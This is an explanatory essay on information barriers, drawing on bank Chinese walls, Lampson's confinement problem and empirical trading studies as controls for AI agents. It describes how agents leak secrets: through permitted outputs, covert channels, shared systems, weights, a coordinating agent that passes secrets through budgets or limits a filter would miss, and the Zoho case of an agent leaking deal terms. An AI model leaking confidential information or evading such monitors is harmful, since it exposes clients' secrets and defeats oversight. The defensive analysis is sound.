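# How well information barriers work as a safety control for AI agents

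## What an information barrier is and how information gets past one

An information barrier is a set of rules and technical limits meant to stop certain information from reaching certain people, systems or agents. Banks have kept such barriers between their departments since the 1960s. AI agents, as the term is used here, are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as search, files and email. An information barrier can serve as a safety control for them because an agent cannot misuse or pass on information it does not have.

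A bank might give all its staff the same agent. In the morning, the agent helps the merger team prepare a secret takeover. In the afternoon, a trader asks it about the bank's recent activity in the target company's shares. *GenAI on Wall Street* (Shen, 2025) describes a nearly identical exchange. The trader asks for the past 30 days' activity in a stock, and the answer gives the average daily trading volume, then adds that the acquisition is due to be signed on Wednesday of next week. The secret gets out without the trader asking for it or anyone breaking into a system.

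Shen's case is hypothetical but plausible. *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that more US brokers are trying out tools that plan and carry out tasks across several systems. FINRA, which oversees those brokers, warns that agents working on sensitive data may unintentionally disclose or misuse it. At least one deal has already leaked this way. In November 2025 Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, received an email that offered a startup for sale and named a rival bidder and the price it had offered. Vembu said the startup's AI agent then apologised for the leak, according to *"It was my fault" AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu* (The Week, 2025).

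Specifying a barrier requires naming three things: the information, the party that must not have it, and the paths between them. In the bank, the information is the takeover and anything from which a trader could infer it. *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) reprints a policy that the broker Merrill Lynch adopted in 1968, which covered material information "and conclusions based thereon". The party is the trading desk. The agent is harder to classify, because it has to know about the deal in the morning but is a path by which the deal can reach the trader in the afternoon. A rule that only gives the agent permission to read deal files therefore does little to keep the information from the trader.

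### The Chinese wall

The older finance name for an information barrier inside one firm is a Chinese wall. Varn explains that it arose from a conflict between two duties. A firm that advises companies and also sells shares to the public must keep the companies' information confidential, but it must also tell customers anything it knows that bears on their purchase. If its bankers learn that a client is in trouble, the firm seems to do wrong whether or not it tells customers. The wall keeps the information inside the department that received it, so the people who sell and trade shares don't have it.

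The information a barrier is meant to contain is material nonpublic information. Under the US tests given in Poblador's *Insider Trading and Securities Fraud*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it significant in making a decision, and nonpublic if the general public cannot get it.

Varn traces the wall through a few early episodes. In 1961 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, held that a broker broke the antifraud rules by selling shares after an employee with a link to the company's board passed on word of a dividend cut. The New York Stock Exchange told its members in 1962 that a broker who sits on a company's board must keep its secrets even from business partners. Merrill Lynch, while preparing a bond issue for Douglas Aircraft, learned that Douglas's earnings would fall well short of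 public predictions and told certain favoured institutions. They sold Douglas shares, in trades that the SEC's staff dated to about 20–24 June 1966, while Merrill Lynch's retail arm was buying the shares for customers who had not been told. The 1968 policy was part of the settlement. The SEC approved of it but declined to say that such a wall would protect a firm in all circumstances.

Dolgopolov, in *The Origins of Modern Regulation of Information Flows in Securities Markets*, emphasizes money more than legal doctrine. Stock exchanges fixed brokerage commissions at the time, and brokers used inside information to attract commission business. On this account, the barrier took away a way of winning customers, which helps explain why it needed a regulator's backing. US law has since required brokers to have written procedures of this kind, and computer scientists have turned the idea into a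 formal access rule, the Brewer–Nash model.

### What an agent carries from one job to the next

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that act independently toward complex goals with limited human oversight. For an information barrier, the most important feature of such a system is where it stores information.

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Any other information it uses has to be in its context, the text it is given while it works, which includes instructions, documents and tool results. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish. Many agents also have a memory, a file or database that the system writes to during one run and copies into the context of a later one.

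Information about the takeover could carry over from the bank's morning work to its afternoon work in four ways. The bank may have left the same context open, the agent may have saved a note to memory, or its search tool may still have access to the merger team's folder. The deal could also be in the model's weights if the bank trained the model on the bank's documents. Starting every run with an empty context prevents only the first.

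### Access, onward flow and misuse

People who ask for a barrier may want to prevent access, onward flow or misuse, and each aim needs different controls. Preventing access means the trader cannot open the deal folder. Preventing onward flow means the banker who can open it cannot get its contents to the trader. Preventing misuse means stopping the banker, who already knows the contents, from buying the target's shares, and folder permissions cannot do that.

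Banks use separate controls for access to information, its movement between departments, and its misuse. NASD (1991), the brokers' regulatory association at the time, set out minimum standards together with the New York Stock Exchange. Separate premises and records limit access, and compliance staff supervise what passes between departments. To guard against misuse, firms keep a watch list of securities whose trading compliance staff examine closely, and a restricted list of securities in which they limit or forbid trading. When bankers need an analyst's help on a deal, they bring the analyst "over the wall". The firm records the name, the department, the date, the company concerned and who asked, and from then on treats the analyst as a temporary member of the banking department. Because the analyst now has access to the deal information, the firm has to rely on supervision and the trading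 lists.

An agent with the deal in its context is in the same position as the analyst. If it also has authority to trade, it can do damage by trading on the information without telling anyone. A filter that scans outgoing messages for secrets would miss this, because the message would contain only an ordinary order to buy shares.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have had a precise version of the onward-flow problem for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) observed that designers of protection systems worried mostly about unauthorized access, which they already knew how to prevent well enough. Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program and has to give it private data, such as financial accounts for a tax program. The confinement problem is how to keep the program from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted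 a solution that would prevent any program from leaking data, even if it also stopped the program from working.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places that the confined program can write and some unconfined program can read, then or later. Files are the obvious case. A file lock will also do, since one program can open and close a file in a pattern that another program tests for, one bit at a time.
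- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service. Even on a restricted form it could hide a few bits, perhaps tens of bits.
- Covert channels are effects "not intended for information transfer at all". A program that varies its balance of computing and disk use changes how the whole machine performs, and another program can observe the changes. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

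Later usage counts many storage tricks as covert channels too, and keeps the term side channel for leaks of this sort that nobody intends.

Lampson's proposed rules carry over to agents up to a point. A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, so a confined agent must start each call with an empty context and no memory. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", and an agent without tools is hardly an agent. The workable rule is transitivity, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. An agent breaks this rule if it is behind a barrier and hands work to an untrusted agent outside it.

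Another approach is masking, in which the caller determines in advance everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary. Lampson conceded that enforcement might take a lot of resources and suggested that some customers would accept a limit on the covert channels' capacity instead. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce efficiency unreasonably.

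For agents, that ordering looks wrong. A customer can compute a bill beforehand, but nobody can fix the wording of an agent's email in advance, because the agent is needed to write it. The legitimate channel, which carried tens of bits in Lampson's example, is now several paragraphs of free prose, and the reader may be the person who must not learn the information. Lampson also assumed that the program might be built to leak, whereas the trader's answer and Vembu's email can leak information without any such intent.

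*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) continues Lampson's line of work. It attaches a label to every value an agent handles and passes the labels on through every step of the computation. The paper proves that data cannot influence results that its label bars it from influencing, and a computer has checked the proof for the actual program that calls the model. The guarantee is "termination-insensitive", which means it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes. It also takes the labels as given, so somebody still has to mark the deal file as secret.

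### Five routes past a barrier

Lampson's channels describe the medium that carries information past a barrier. Someone who builds a barrier also needs to check five routes by which it can fail.

The plainest way information gets past a barrier is through an agent's misuse of a permitted path. The agent is allowed to read the files and write to the recipient, but it includes too much. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine models in 125 simulated office tasks, each with four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. At least one sensitive item leaked in 15.8% of cases with the best model and 50.9% with the worst, and every leak happened with the permissions working as designed. Agents leaked more when writing to a superior than to staff. The documents were synthetic, the judge was another language model (it agreed with human labels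 83–91% of the time), and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates will not last.

Information can also get past a barrier through a system that both sides use, even if they never communicate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that serves several people within one context and has no reliable way to track whose information is whose. It cites a leakage rate of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings among several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. Using separate agents does not remove the problem if they share infrastructure. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent, a finance agent and a browsing agent that each behave well, but whose common operator can combine the information they hold. Banks have had the same problem with virtual data rooms, the online folders where bidders read deal documents.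 Pinedo (2012), in *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, reports that examiners found no formal procedures to shut out investors who had dropped out of a deal, or to close the room afterwards.

People can infer protected information from facts they are allowed to see, without opening a forbidden document. NASD warned that the scope and form of a request can tip off the person who receives it. If a banker asks the research department for everything it has on one mid-sized chemicals company by Friday, the department can infer that the bank may be working on a deal involving that company. The barrier itself can also reveal information. If an agent answers questions about every stock except one, its refusal suggests that the firm has confidential information about that stock. A restricted list sent to the whole firm has the same weakness, whereas a watch list reveals less because few people see it.

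File permissions cannot block knowledge already in an agent's weights, because the agent can use it without opening a file. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which revealed users' names and home addresses in conversation in 2021. They also cite Amazon, which warned its staff in 2023 not to share confidential information with ChatGPT after finding outputs that closely resembled its own data. The Amazon case is weaker evidence, because the resemblance does not establish where the outputs came from.

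Last, a party may sit above the barrier, with access to information from both sides. Merrill Lynch's policy let the underwriters share confidential information with "senior executives of the firm". More than forty years later, the SEC (2012) reported that a senior executive at some brokers could hold secrets from one unit while overseeing another that might profit from them, with few if any restrictions. Shen's main rule for AI tools is that an application should reach only the data its user may see. This restricts a trader's assistant agent, but an executive's can still reach data from both sides. An agent that coordinates other agents across the bank can gain the same access. Shen also advises separate versions of the tool for separate divisions, which helps with shared systems, but somebody at the top still has access to two of them.

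### Three questions to ask of any barrier

Does information cross? Does anyone notice when it does? And what useful work does the barrier prevent?

The second question needs to be asked separately because, as Lampson pointed out, a program that leaks generally gives no indication of it, whereas a program that computes wrongly leaves its customer with wrong results as evidence. The SEC's examiners found a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between staff who held secrets and staff who could trade on them. A firm with that kind of contact could report no breaches for years, and the report would be weak evidence that nothing had leaked. Vembu knew of the startup's leak because the secret was written plainly in the email.

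An agent can avoid leaks by sending nothing, but then it can't give recipients the information they need. In tests by Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but shared only 53% of what recipients needed. GPT-4.1 shared 95% and leaked something in 26% of cases. Across the tests, agents that shared more also tended to leak more, but the correlation was moderate (about 0.4), so a barrier could reduce leaks while still letting useful information through.

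Barriers between people have the same drawback, and it can harm outsiders. In *Slade v. Shearson, Hammill*, a 1970s lawsuit that Varn recounts, customers alleged that a broker's salesmen kept promoting a company's shares after the broker's own bankers had learned that the company's cash position was bad. The broker answered that the law forbade it to use what its bankers knew, and that its Chinese wall kept them from telling the salesmen.

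## Evidence from bank trading on whether barriers between people hold

Outsiders cannot directly check a bank's claim that its bankers and traders never discussed a deal, because colleagues can share a secret without writing anything down. But if someone trades on the secret, regulators keep a record of the trade. Researchers therefore look for evidence of leaks in what banks bought and sold.

A single well-timed trade is weak evidence that an information barrier leaked. J.P. Morgan advised Verizon Wireless on its takeover of Rural Cellular, and bought Rural Cellular shares before the deal was announced in July 2007, when they jumped 34%. According to a newspaper report reproduced in UT Austin's *Law professor in Wall Street Journal* (2008), the bank said this was chance, because the arm that bought the shares did not know about the deal. That could well be true, since a large bank trades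 shares in so many companies that some will be takeover targets. To distinguish leaks from chance, a researcher needs a great many trades and an estimate of how often traders without inside information would have been right.

### German banks and their borrowers

European Union law lets a bank trade a company's shares while its loan officers hold inside information about that company, as long as effective internal barriers keep the information from the traders. The working paper *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023, revised July 2026) tested whether such barriers worked at banks in Germany between 2012 and 2017.

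The study combines two sets of records that supervisors had never linked. The central bank's credit register shows which banks lend to which companies, and the markets supervisor, BaFin, holds a report of every securities trade by a bank with a German licence. The sample covers 47 banks and 618 listed non-financial companies. It includes about 168 million trades that the banks made for their own accounts, and 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, profit warnings and mergers.

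A bank is a company's relationship bank if it is the company's largest lender or provides at least 25% of its loans. German law requires the bank to obtain financial information before lending, and loan contracts commonly require the borrower to report material changes in its business. If this private information reaches the trading desk, relationship banks should trade better than other banks just before news about their borrowers comes out.

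The benchmark is a trading desk that buys or sells at random. It has a 50% chance of picking the side that the news will favour before an event, and a 50% chance of reversing that trade afterwards, so it gets both right 25% of the time. Across all banks and events, the actual figure was 25.7%, only slightly better than chance.

Relationship banks did better when the news was hard to foresee. This test covered unscheduled announcements about earnings, forecasts and dividends that moved the share price by more than 2% relative to the market. Around these events, other banks got the round trip right 25.8% of the time. Banks with a lending relationship did so about 32% of the time, a difference of 6.2 percentage points.

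If a desk with leaked information always gets the round trip right, and a desk without it succeeds 25.8% of the time, leaks behind about 8% of the relationship banks' trades would produce the whole gain. On the first leg alone, other banks picked the right side 49.7% of the time and a relationship added 9.2 points, so the same calculation implies leaks behind about 18% of trades. These rough estimates may differ because some informed desks bought early and then held on. By either estimate, most of the relationship banks' trades look like other banks' trades.

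The round-trip measure ignores how much a bank buys. For that, the authors took each bank's purchases minus its sales over the 14 days before an event, divided by the company's total number of shares, and estimated this equation:

net purchases = β₁ × relationship + β₂ × relationship × good news + event effect + bank-and-industry effect

The event effect restricts the comparison to banks facing the same news. The bank-and-industry effect removes any constant pattern in how a given bank trades a given industry. β₂ then measures how much more a relationship bank buys before good news than before bad, beyond the same difference at other banks. It was 0.03 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the company's shares for all events, 0.20 for unscheduled ones, and 0.31 for unscheduled ones that moved the price by more than 2%. For the sample's average company, worth €2.2 billion, 0.31 basis points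 is about €68,000 of shares. The figure is small partly because the average includes the many events before which a bank did not trade at all. Relationship banks built these positions mostly in the two weeks before the event and reversed them within about a month.

Haselmann and colleagues valued every position daily and found that a lending relationship brought a bank roughly €400,000 a quarter in extra trading profit on that borrower's shares. A relationship bank had 11 such borrowers on average, so it would gain about €4.4 million a quarter. The desks lost a little money on average on shares of companies without a relationship. The researchers also estimated a gain of about €800,000 by comparing the same bank and company with and without a relationship, but the lower figure is safer to use because the higher one is only 1.65 times its standard error and could plausibly be due to chance.

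### Could it be skill?

A bank that lends to a chemicals company may trade its shares well simply because it understands the chemicals industry. The equation partly accounts for this by comparing a bank's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies from the same industry. Skill should also help most with scheduled news, which analysts can prepare for, but the relationship banks' advantage was larger for unscheduled news. The advantage disappeared when the price moved by less than 2%.

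A better test uses the dates of the loans. Expertise takes time to build and should outlast a loan, whereas the borrower's private reports stop when the lending stops. For the same bank and company, the extra buying before good news was about 0.27 basis points during the lending relationship and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after it ended.

A bank collects fresh information before it grants a loan, and its trading after new loans supports the same conclusion. In the quarter after a new loan that substantially raised the bank's share of a company's borrowing, the extra buying was more than three times what it was in other quarters (0.85 basis points against 0.24). When much smaller loans were also counted, the difference was not statistically significant.

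The most telling test involves companies to which the bank does not lend. If one of the bank's borrowers is about to merge with such a company, the bank could learn of the merger from the borrower, but it has no private source for the other company's ordinary news. Around joint events like this, banks were about 20 points more likely to get the round trip right in the other company's shares. They had no advantage around that company's other events, where general skill at trading its shares would also have helped. The 20-point estimate is based on only 742 observations, so its exact size is uncertain.

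Some doubt remains because a bank may follow a company's public statements more closely while it has money at stake, and that attention could help a trader guess at a merger. Attention less easily explains why the advantage appears only when the news surprises everyone else. The results also come mostly from a small group of institutions, since five banks account for 83% of the relationships, but they hold when any single bank is excluded.

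The way the banks traded suggests that some of the leaking was deliberate. Relationship banks tended to build their successful positions through many small trades, though splitting an order can also be an innocent way to avoid moving the price. A bank also changed how it traded a company's shares when it began or stopped lending to that company. Relationship banks' advantage disappeared for events that moved the price by more than 10%, and nearly all the insider trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports for 2012–2017 involved moves above that size. Other traders seem to have been wary of these banks. Relationship banks got worse prices on their borrowers' shares in direct deals, where each side knows who the other is, than on anonymous exchanges. The difference was more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

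### Risk managers above the barrier

Information could reach the traders without anyone disclosing it. Regulators require a bank to manage its risks centrally, so someone with access to both sides of the barrier has to add up what the bank could lose on a company across its loans and its share trading.

Suppose the trading desk has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the loan officers then learn that a buyer is about to offer a high price for the company. The risk manager can see that the desk is heading for a loss. The rules forbid telling the traders about the offer, but the risk manager can still cut the amount the desk may bet against the company. The traders then have to buy shares back just before the offer is announced. If they notice that the limit changed only for this company, they can also work out that something is coming.

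Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, so they looked at what the desks held 15 days before each event. Ahead of good news, relationship banks that had bet against the borrower bought an extra 0.81 basis points of its shares, compared with an extra 0.16 for those that already owned shares and 0.04 for those with no position. Ahead of bad news, banks that owned shares sold, while banks that owned none did not start betting against the borrower. Limits would produce roughly this pattern, because a limit can force a desk to shrink a position but gives it no reason to open one.

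The pattern doesn't prove that the information reached traders through risk managers. A trader who hears bad news from a loan officer would also start by selling what the desk owns. Risk limits also can't explain why desks that already owned shares bought more before good news. Some of the information may have passed through risk management, and some probably passed through conversation.

Even so, a coordinating AI agent that sets budgets, priorities or limits for agents on both sides of a barrier can pass on a secret in the same way, through decisions that a message filter would not flag.

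### Dealers and funds in the shekel market

Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, found that barriers held in the market for the Israeli shekel, where banking groups own both dealers, which trade currency with clients, and funds, which invest. Barriers separate a group's dealer from its funds but don't separate the funds from one another, so they could compare firms under the same owner with and without a barrier between them. The Bank of Israel supplied a nearly complete record of about 21 million trades between January 2019 and March 2024, involving 46 dealers and 7,775 funds.

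The method starts with a day when a dealer makes a trade in the largest 0.1% of all its trades. Firms tend to make large trades when they know something valuable, so a tip to a sister fund would be worth most then. The test is whether the sister fund trades more than usual. Its volume includes both purchases and sales, on the assumption that a fund with important new information would adjust its holdings.

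The authors subtracted the change in volume at unrelated funds, which have a different owner and never trade with the dealer, because public news or the large trade itself might make every fund trade more that day. A sister fund and a dealer might also react to the same outside source, such as a research service that both subscribe to. In that case the fund would sometimes trade first, and its volume would start to rise before the day of the large trade. The authors found no such early rise.

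They measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each firm's daily volume normally varies:

| Large trade by | Response at | Barrier between them | Change in daily volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Funds with the same owner | Yes | None detected (rises above 0.53 ruled out) |
| Dealer | Funds that often trade with it | No | +0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer with the same owner | Yes | None detected (rises above 0.08 ruled out) |
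| Fund | Dealers it often trades with | No | +0.18 |
| Fund | Other funds with the same owner | No | +1.80 |

A null result means little if the method cannot detect sharing, and two of the comparisons address this. Earlier research had shown that dealers share information with funds that trade with them regularly. The method detected this sharing, even though the comparison left out any pair that traded with each other on the day of the large trade or in the five days after it. The second comparison tests whether firms under one owner would share information if nothing stopped them. Sister funds have no barrier between them, and they showed the largest response in the table. That figure excludes funds that use the same dealers. Among sister funds that do, the response was 3.15, so a common dealer can make sharing between two funds look greater than it is.

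The evidence that barriers hold is stronger for information passing from funds to dealers than from dealers to funds. When a fund made the large trade, the data rule out a response at its sister dealer even half as big as the response at ordinary trading partners. When a dealer made the large trade, a response at its sister funds up to two-thirds as big as that of ordinary partners would still fit the data. The analysis could therefore have missed a moderate flow of tips from dealers to sister funds, but not a flow as large as the one seen between sister funds.

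The barriers also stopped ordinary business. Dealers traded about $2.8 billion a day with funds outside their own groups, but made only four trades with their sister funds in more than five years, worth $5.51 in total.

### Mergers, analysts and a contrary result

Evidence from takeovers looks more like the German result. In *Pre-announcement merger trading by investment bank-affiliated mutual funds*, Mooney (2020) examined whether mutual funds buy shares in takeover targets advised by an investment bank in the same group. The funds bought into about 22% of these targets before the announcement, compared with 2% of targets their bank was not advising, according to Thomas Jefferson University's *Confidential Information* (2020). The funds were also more likely to sell before a merger fell through, which is harder to explain by a general preference for the bank's clients.

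The gap between 22% and 2% is much wider than anything in the German data, but it is weaker evidence of leaking. Companies that hire a large bank may be bigger and better known than other targets, so more funds would own them anyway. Mooney found that the results held after correcting for this kind of selection, but acknowledges in Thomas Jefferson University's *Do Big Banks Skirt M&A Laws?* that it is difficult to show that hiring the bank caused the purchases. Mutual funds in general do not seem to anticipate takeovers. In *Institutional Trading Around M&A Announcements*, Fich, Lantushenko and Sialm (2019) found that mutual funds as a group reduced their holdings in companies about to become targets, while hedge funds increased theirs by 7.2%.

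Leaks can also show up in forecasts. In *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, Martin and Chen (2011) studied bank analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Like traders, these analysts are not supposed to receive secrets from the lending side. After a bank made a loan, its analysts became more accurate about the borrower, compared with independent analysts following the same company and with their own forecasts for companies that had not borrowed. The improvement was about 17% of the average forecast error. It appeared when the bank was the lead arranger, the lender that organises a loan on behalf of several banks, but not when the bank was only a participant. It was also concentrated among borrowers with bad news.

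A 2012 study by Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu conflicts with these results. According to Haselmann and colleagues, it used records of individual trades and found little sign that investment banks advising on deals traded on what they knew, either before takeovers or earnings announcements. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu argued that this casts doubt on earlier findings of leaks, which typically relied on end-of-quarter lists of institutions' holdings. Such lists cannot show whether a fund bought shares the day before an announcement or two months earlier.

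### Why the studies disagree

The 2012 study and the German one reached different results largely because they examined different kinds of trades. Griffin and co-authors studied trades that banks made for clients and as market makers, firms that stand ready to buy from or sell to anyone. When Haselmann and colleagues tested client trades and market making separately, they found no significant effect in either. Their result comes from trades in which the bank was betting its own money. They suggest that they found no effect in market making because computers do most of it, at least on the largest German exchange. The two studies can both be right, and a bank that checked only its client trades for leaks could wrongly conclude that its barrier worked.

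The shekel result is harder to reconcile with the German one because the two studies differ in almost every respect. Lee and colleagues point to the period. Their data begin in 2019, while the German data end in 2017, when US regulators were still phasing in the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They say that a US firm can now face prosecution for a weak barrier even if no one misused any information, and that large fines are routine. None of the earlier studies they list uses data from after 2013.

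It is plausible that US regulators tightened their enforcement of barriers, but not that they suddenly began it in 2018. The SEC's settlement with Merrill Lynch came half a century earlier, and its examinations of barriers were public by 2012. In January 2008, regulators were reviewing banks' trades ahead of mergers, as the report on J.P. Morgan's purchase also noted. Reviews and examinations are not penalties, so they cannot show how strict enforcement was, but Lee and colleagues say that legal proceedings confirmed violations from before the crisis.

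US enforcement could explain only part of the difference, because the German study covers German shares and banks with German licences, which answer to BaFin under European rules. Germany tightened its own rules during the study: by July 2016, banks that traded heavily on their own account had to move that business into a separate subsidiary. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of leaking before and after the change. The law left risk management at the centre of the group, so it did not close the route by which they suspect information leaks. Not all findings from after the crisis are reassuring, either. Lee and colleagues cite Kondor and Pintér (2022), who found that funds earned more when their sister dealers did more business with well-connected clients.

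Barriers may also work better for information that loses its value quickly. In the currency market, prices adjust to news so fast that Lee and colleagues expect a private advantage to last no more than a few trading days. A leak there has to happen quickly to be worth anything, and compliance staff may find quick communication between separate offices easier to stop. A loan officer, by contrast, may know for weeks that a company will miss its forecast, and the announcement will move the company's share price by several percent. The officer needs only one brief, unmonitored conversation with a trader during those weeks to pass the information on.

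The shekel method can also miss leaks of the kind that seem to have occurred in Germany. Because it starts from a large trade by the firm that holds the information, it would never test for a leak from a loan officer, who makes no trades. It counts total volume and ignores direction, so it would show no change if a fund that had planned to sell bought the same amount after a tip. A fund could also avoid detection by spreading its extra trades over several weeks or using the tip in another market. Splitting an order within one day would not hide it, because the method adds up the whole day's volume. Lee and colleagues argue that a firm's reputation with its dealers discourages rapid splitting in this market. The strong response among sister funds shows that the method does catch firms that don't try to hide their trades.

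The German method can also underestimate the effect of leaks. It compares relationship banks with other banks, and Haselmann and colleagues cite evidence that German banks also pass merger news to each other through their joint lending groups. If some of the comparison banks were also tipped off, the true effect of leaks is larger than the gap between the two groups. Every method based on trades misses leaks that don't lead to a trade, including those that persuade a trader not to make one.

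With so few studies, choosing between explanations is a matter of judgement. The most plausible is that the results differ because a German bank's lenders and traders are more closely connected than a dealer and its sister fund. The lenders and traders both risk the bank's own money, and the law requires one department to supervise both. A dealer and its sister fund do little business together, and the fund mostly invests its clients' money, so a central risk manager has less reason to adjust the fund's positions in response to what the dealer learns. Repeating the German comparison on trades made after 2017 would show whether tougher enforcement has narrowed the gap. Applying it to banks whose risk managers do not set limits for individual companies would test the organisational explanation.

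## How firms' barriers failed and how breaches were caught

Enforcement cases often show how a secret crossed a barrier, because regulators can demand a firm's internal documents and question its staff. Trading records can suggest that a secret crossed, but they seldom show how. Enforcement cases come only from firms that got into trouble, so they are better evidence of how barriers fail than of how often they fail.

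### What US law requires of a broker

In 1988 the US Congress required every registered broker to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies and procedures against the misuse of material nonpublic information, a rule that is now Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) explains that the procedures must be reasonably designed for the firm's type of business. They must address misuse by the firm itself as well as by its staff.

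A broker can break this rule even if nobody trades on a secret, either by having inadequate procedures or by ignoring good ones. The SEC therefore does not have to prove an insider trade, which is difficult because the evidence is usually circumstantial and a defendant can offer other reasons for buying the shares. Gore reports in *Over the wall* that over one five-year period in the early 2000s, only about one in four of the cases referred to the FBI ended in a conviction.

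Section 15(g) is also worded so that a broker complies if it designs and enforces reasonable procedures, even if a secret still gets out. A clean record under the section therefore doesn't show that a barrier works.

Courts have said little about what "reasonably designed" means. At a hearing in August 2024, lawyers for the SEC and for Virtu Americas, the broker it was suing, agreed that no earlier decision directly applied, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

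### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas carried out orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. For each completed institutional order, a database held the customer's name, the security, the price, the volume and whether the customer had bought or sold. The SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm or its affiliates could open this database, including the traders working for Virtu's own account. They could log in with either of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff widely knew and often shared. A trader who saw that an institution had been buying a share all day could guess that it would buy more the next day, and buy shares before it did.

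Virtu had told customers that it kept their data behind "information barriers" and a "systematic separation between business groups". According to Sidley (2023), a law firm, such assurances allegedly appeared in presentations, a letter to customers, a press release and answers to customers' due diligence questionnaires. The SEC alleged that in some of them, Virtu said only employees who needed the data could see it.

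The parent company, Virtu Financial (2023), replied that the data had been "hypothetically accessible" to more employees than intended while it merged in the records of a firm it had bought. It said that it had found the problem itself and told SEC examiners about it in 2019, and that none of the more than 30,000 documents it later handed over showed improper use. The SEC never alleged improper use. But Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) notes the allegation that Virtu spotted the weakness in August 2018 and took until April 2019 to fix it.

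The lack of evidence of misuse does not show that there was none. According to Sidley, the SEC also alleged that Virtu did not know which employees were using the database, and so could not test whether any of them had misused it. A shared login can record that someone looked up a customer's trades, but it does not identify the person.

In August 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the contested claims. Scharf (2024), in *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit*, reports that the judge wanted more evidence on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The case never went to trial. On 2 December 2025 the court entered a final judgment, to which Virtu Americas had consented without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgment imposed a $2.5 million penalty and permanently barred the firm from violating Section 15(g) (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025).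 The SEC agreed to drop its other claims, including the fraud claims over what customers had been told and all claims against the parent.

So no court decided whether fifteen months of shared passwords made Virtu's procedures unreasonable. In March 2025, a judge let investors proceed with a separate suit over the company's statements about its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtu Financial Investors Advance Suit Over Trading Data Access* (2025).

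### What examiners found at 19 brokers

Few information barriers have a flaw as obvious as a shared password. In 2012 the SEC published the results of examinations at 19 brokers, including six of the largest in the country, and most of the weaknesses were more ordinary than password sharing.

According to the law firm Proskauer, much of the contact between bankers and traders went undocumented because firms thought there were too many conversations to write down. They relied instead on general prohibitions and expected employees to report their own lapses. Some brokers formally gave traders confidential information for a business reason and recorded that they had done so, but never reviewed what those traders bought and sold.

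The examiners were also concerned about senior executives above the barrier. The SEC later brought a case over the same weakness against an affiliate of the consultancy McKinsey. According to A&O Shearman's *Consulting Firm Settles Allegations That It Had Inadequate Procedures*, some McKinsey partners learned of clients' financial results, planned bankruptcies and mergers through their consulting work. They also sat on the committee overseeing the affiliate's investments, where they could see its holdings and strategies. The affiliate's policies classed these partners as "above the wall", so they could receive both kinds of information without breaking a rule.

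Other gaps were mundane. Some firms put deal teams behind glass walls, where passers-by could read their documents. Some checked who sent and received an email but not what it said, and some did not monitor internal chat rooms. Firms also let employees move from departments that held secrets to departments that traded, without systematically reviewing what those employees already knew.

Examiners preferred controls that don't depend on an employee's memory or judgement. Some banks had software that opened a deal's files only to approved members of its team. Others blocked remote logins and copying to removable drives, or turned off email address autocomplete, which can send confidential information to the wrong person. The SEC also praised brokers that tracked which employees had opened confidential files and checked that key cards and network permissions still matched people's jobs. Pinedo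 describes these as practices that SEC staff "believed to be effective", which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in leaks.

### Failures that separate offices would not have stopped

A barrier can stop confidential information from passing between departments without stopping one department from influencing another. In 2003 ten of the largest US investment firms agreed to pay $1.435 billion to settle claims that their bankers had improperly influenced their research analysts. Favourable research helped the bankers win fees from companies, and a banker could urge an analyst to write a misleading report without sharing any confidential information. So in addition to physical separation, the settlement ended bankers' control over research budgets and barred analysts from joining them on sales pitches.

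Deutsche Bank's barrier failed because of its definitions. The bank forbade analysts to share "research in process" with customers, but it counted research as in process only once the analyst had definitely decided to publish and had a developed thesis. Analysts could therefore share new ideas while still drafting. The bank also treated a changed earnings estimate as material only if it moved by more than 10%, and had no specific policy for trading ideas meant to last less than two weeks. Barrack and colleagues report that some analysts told individual customers to sell shares they publicly rated "hold". Even a filter that applied the bank's definitions perfectly would have let much of this through. An agent's operator runs the same risk when writing rules for which documents count as secret.

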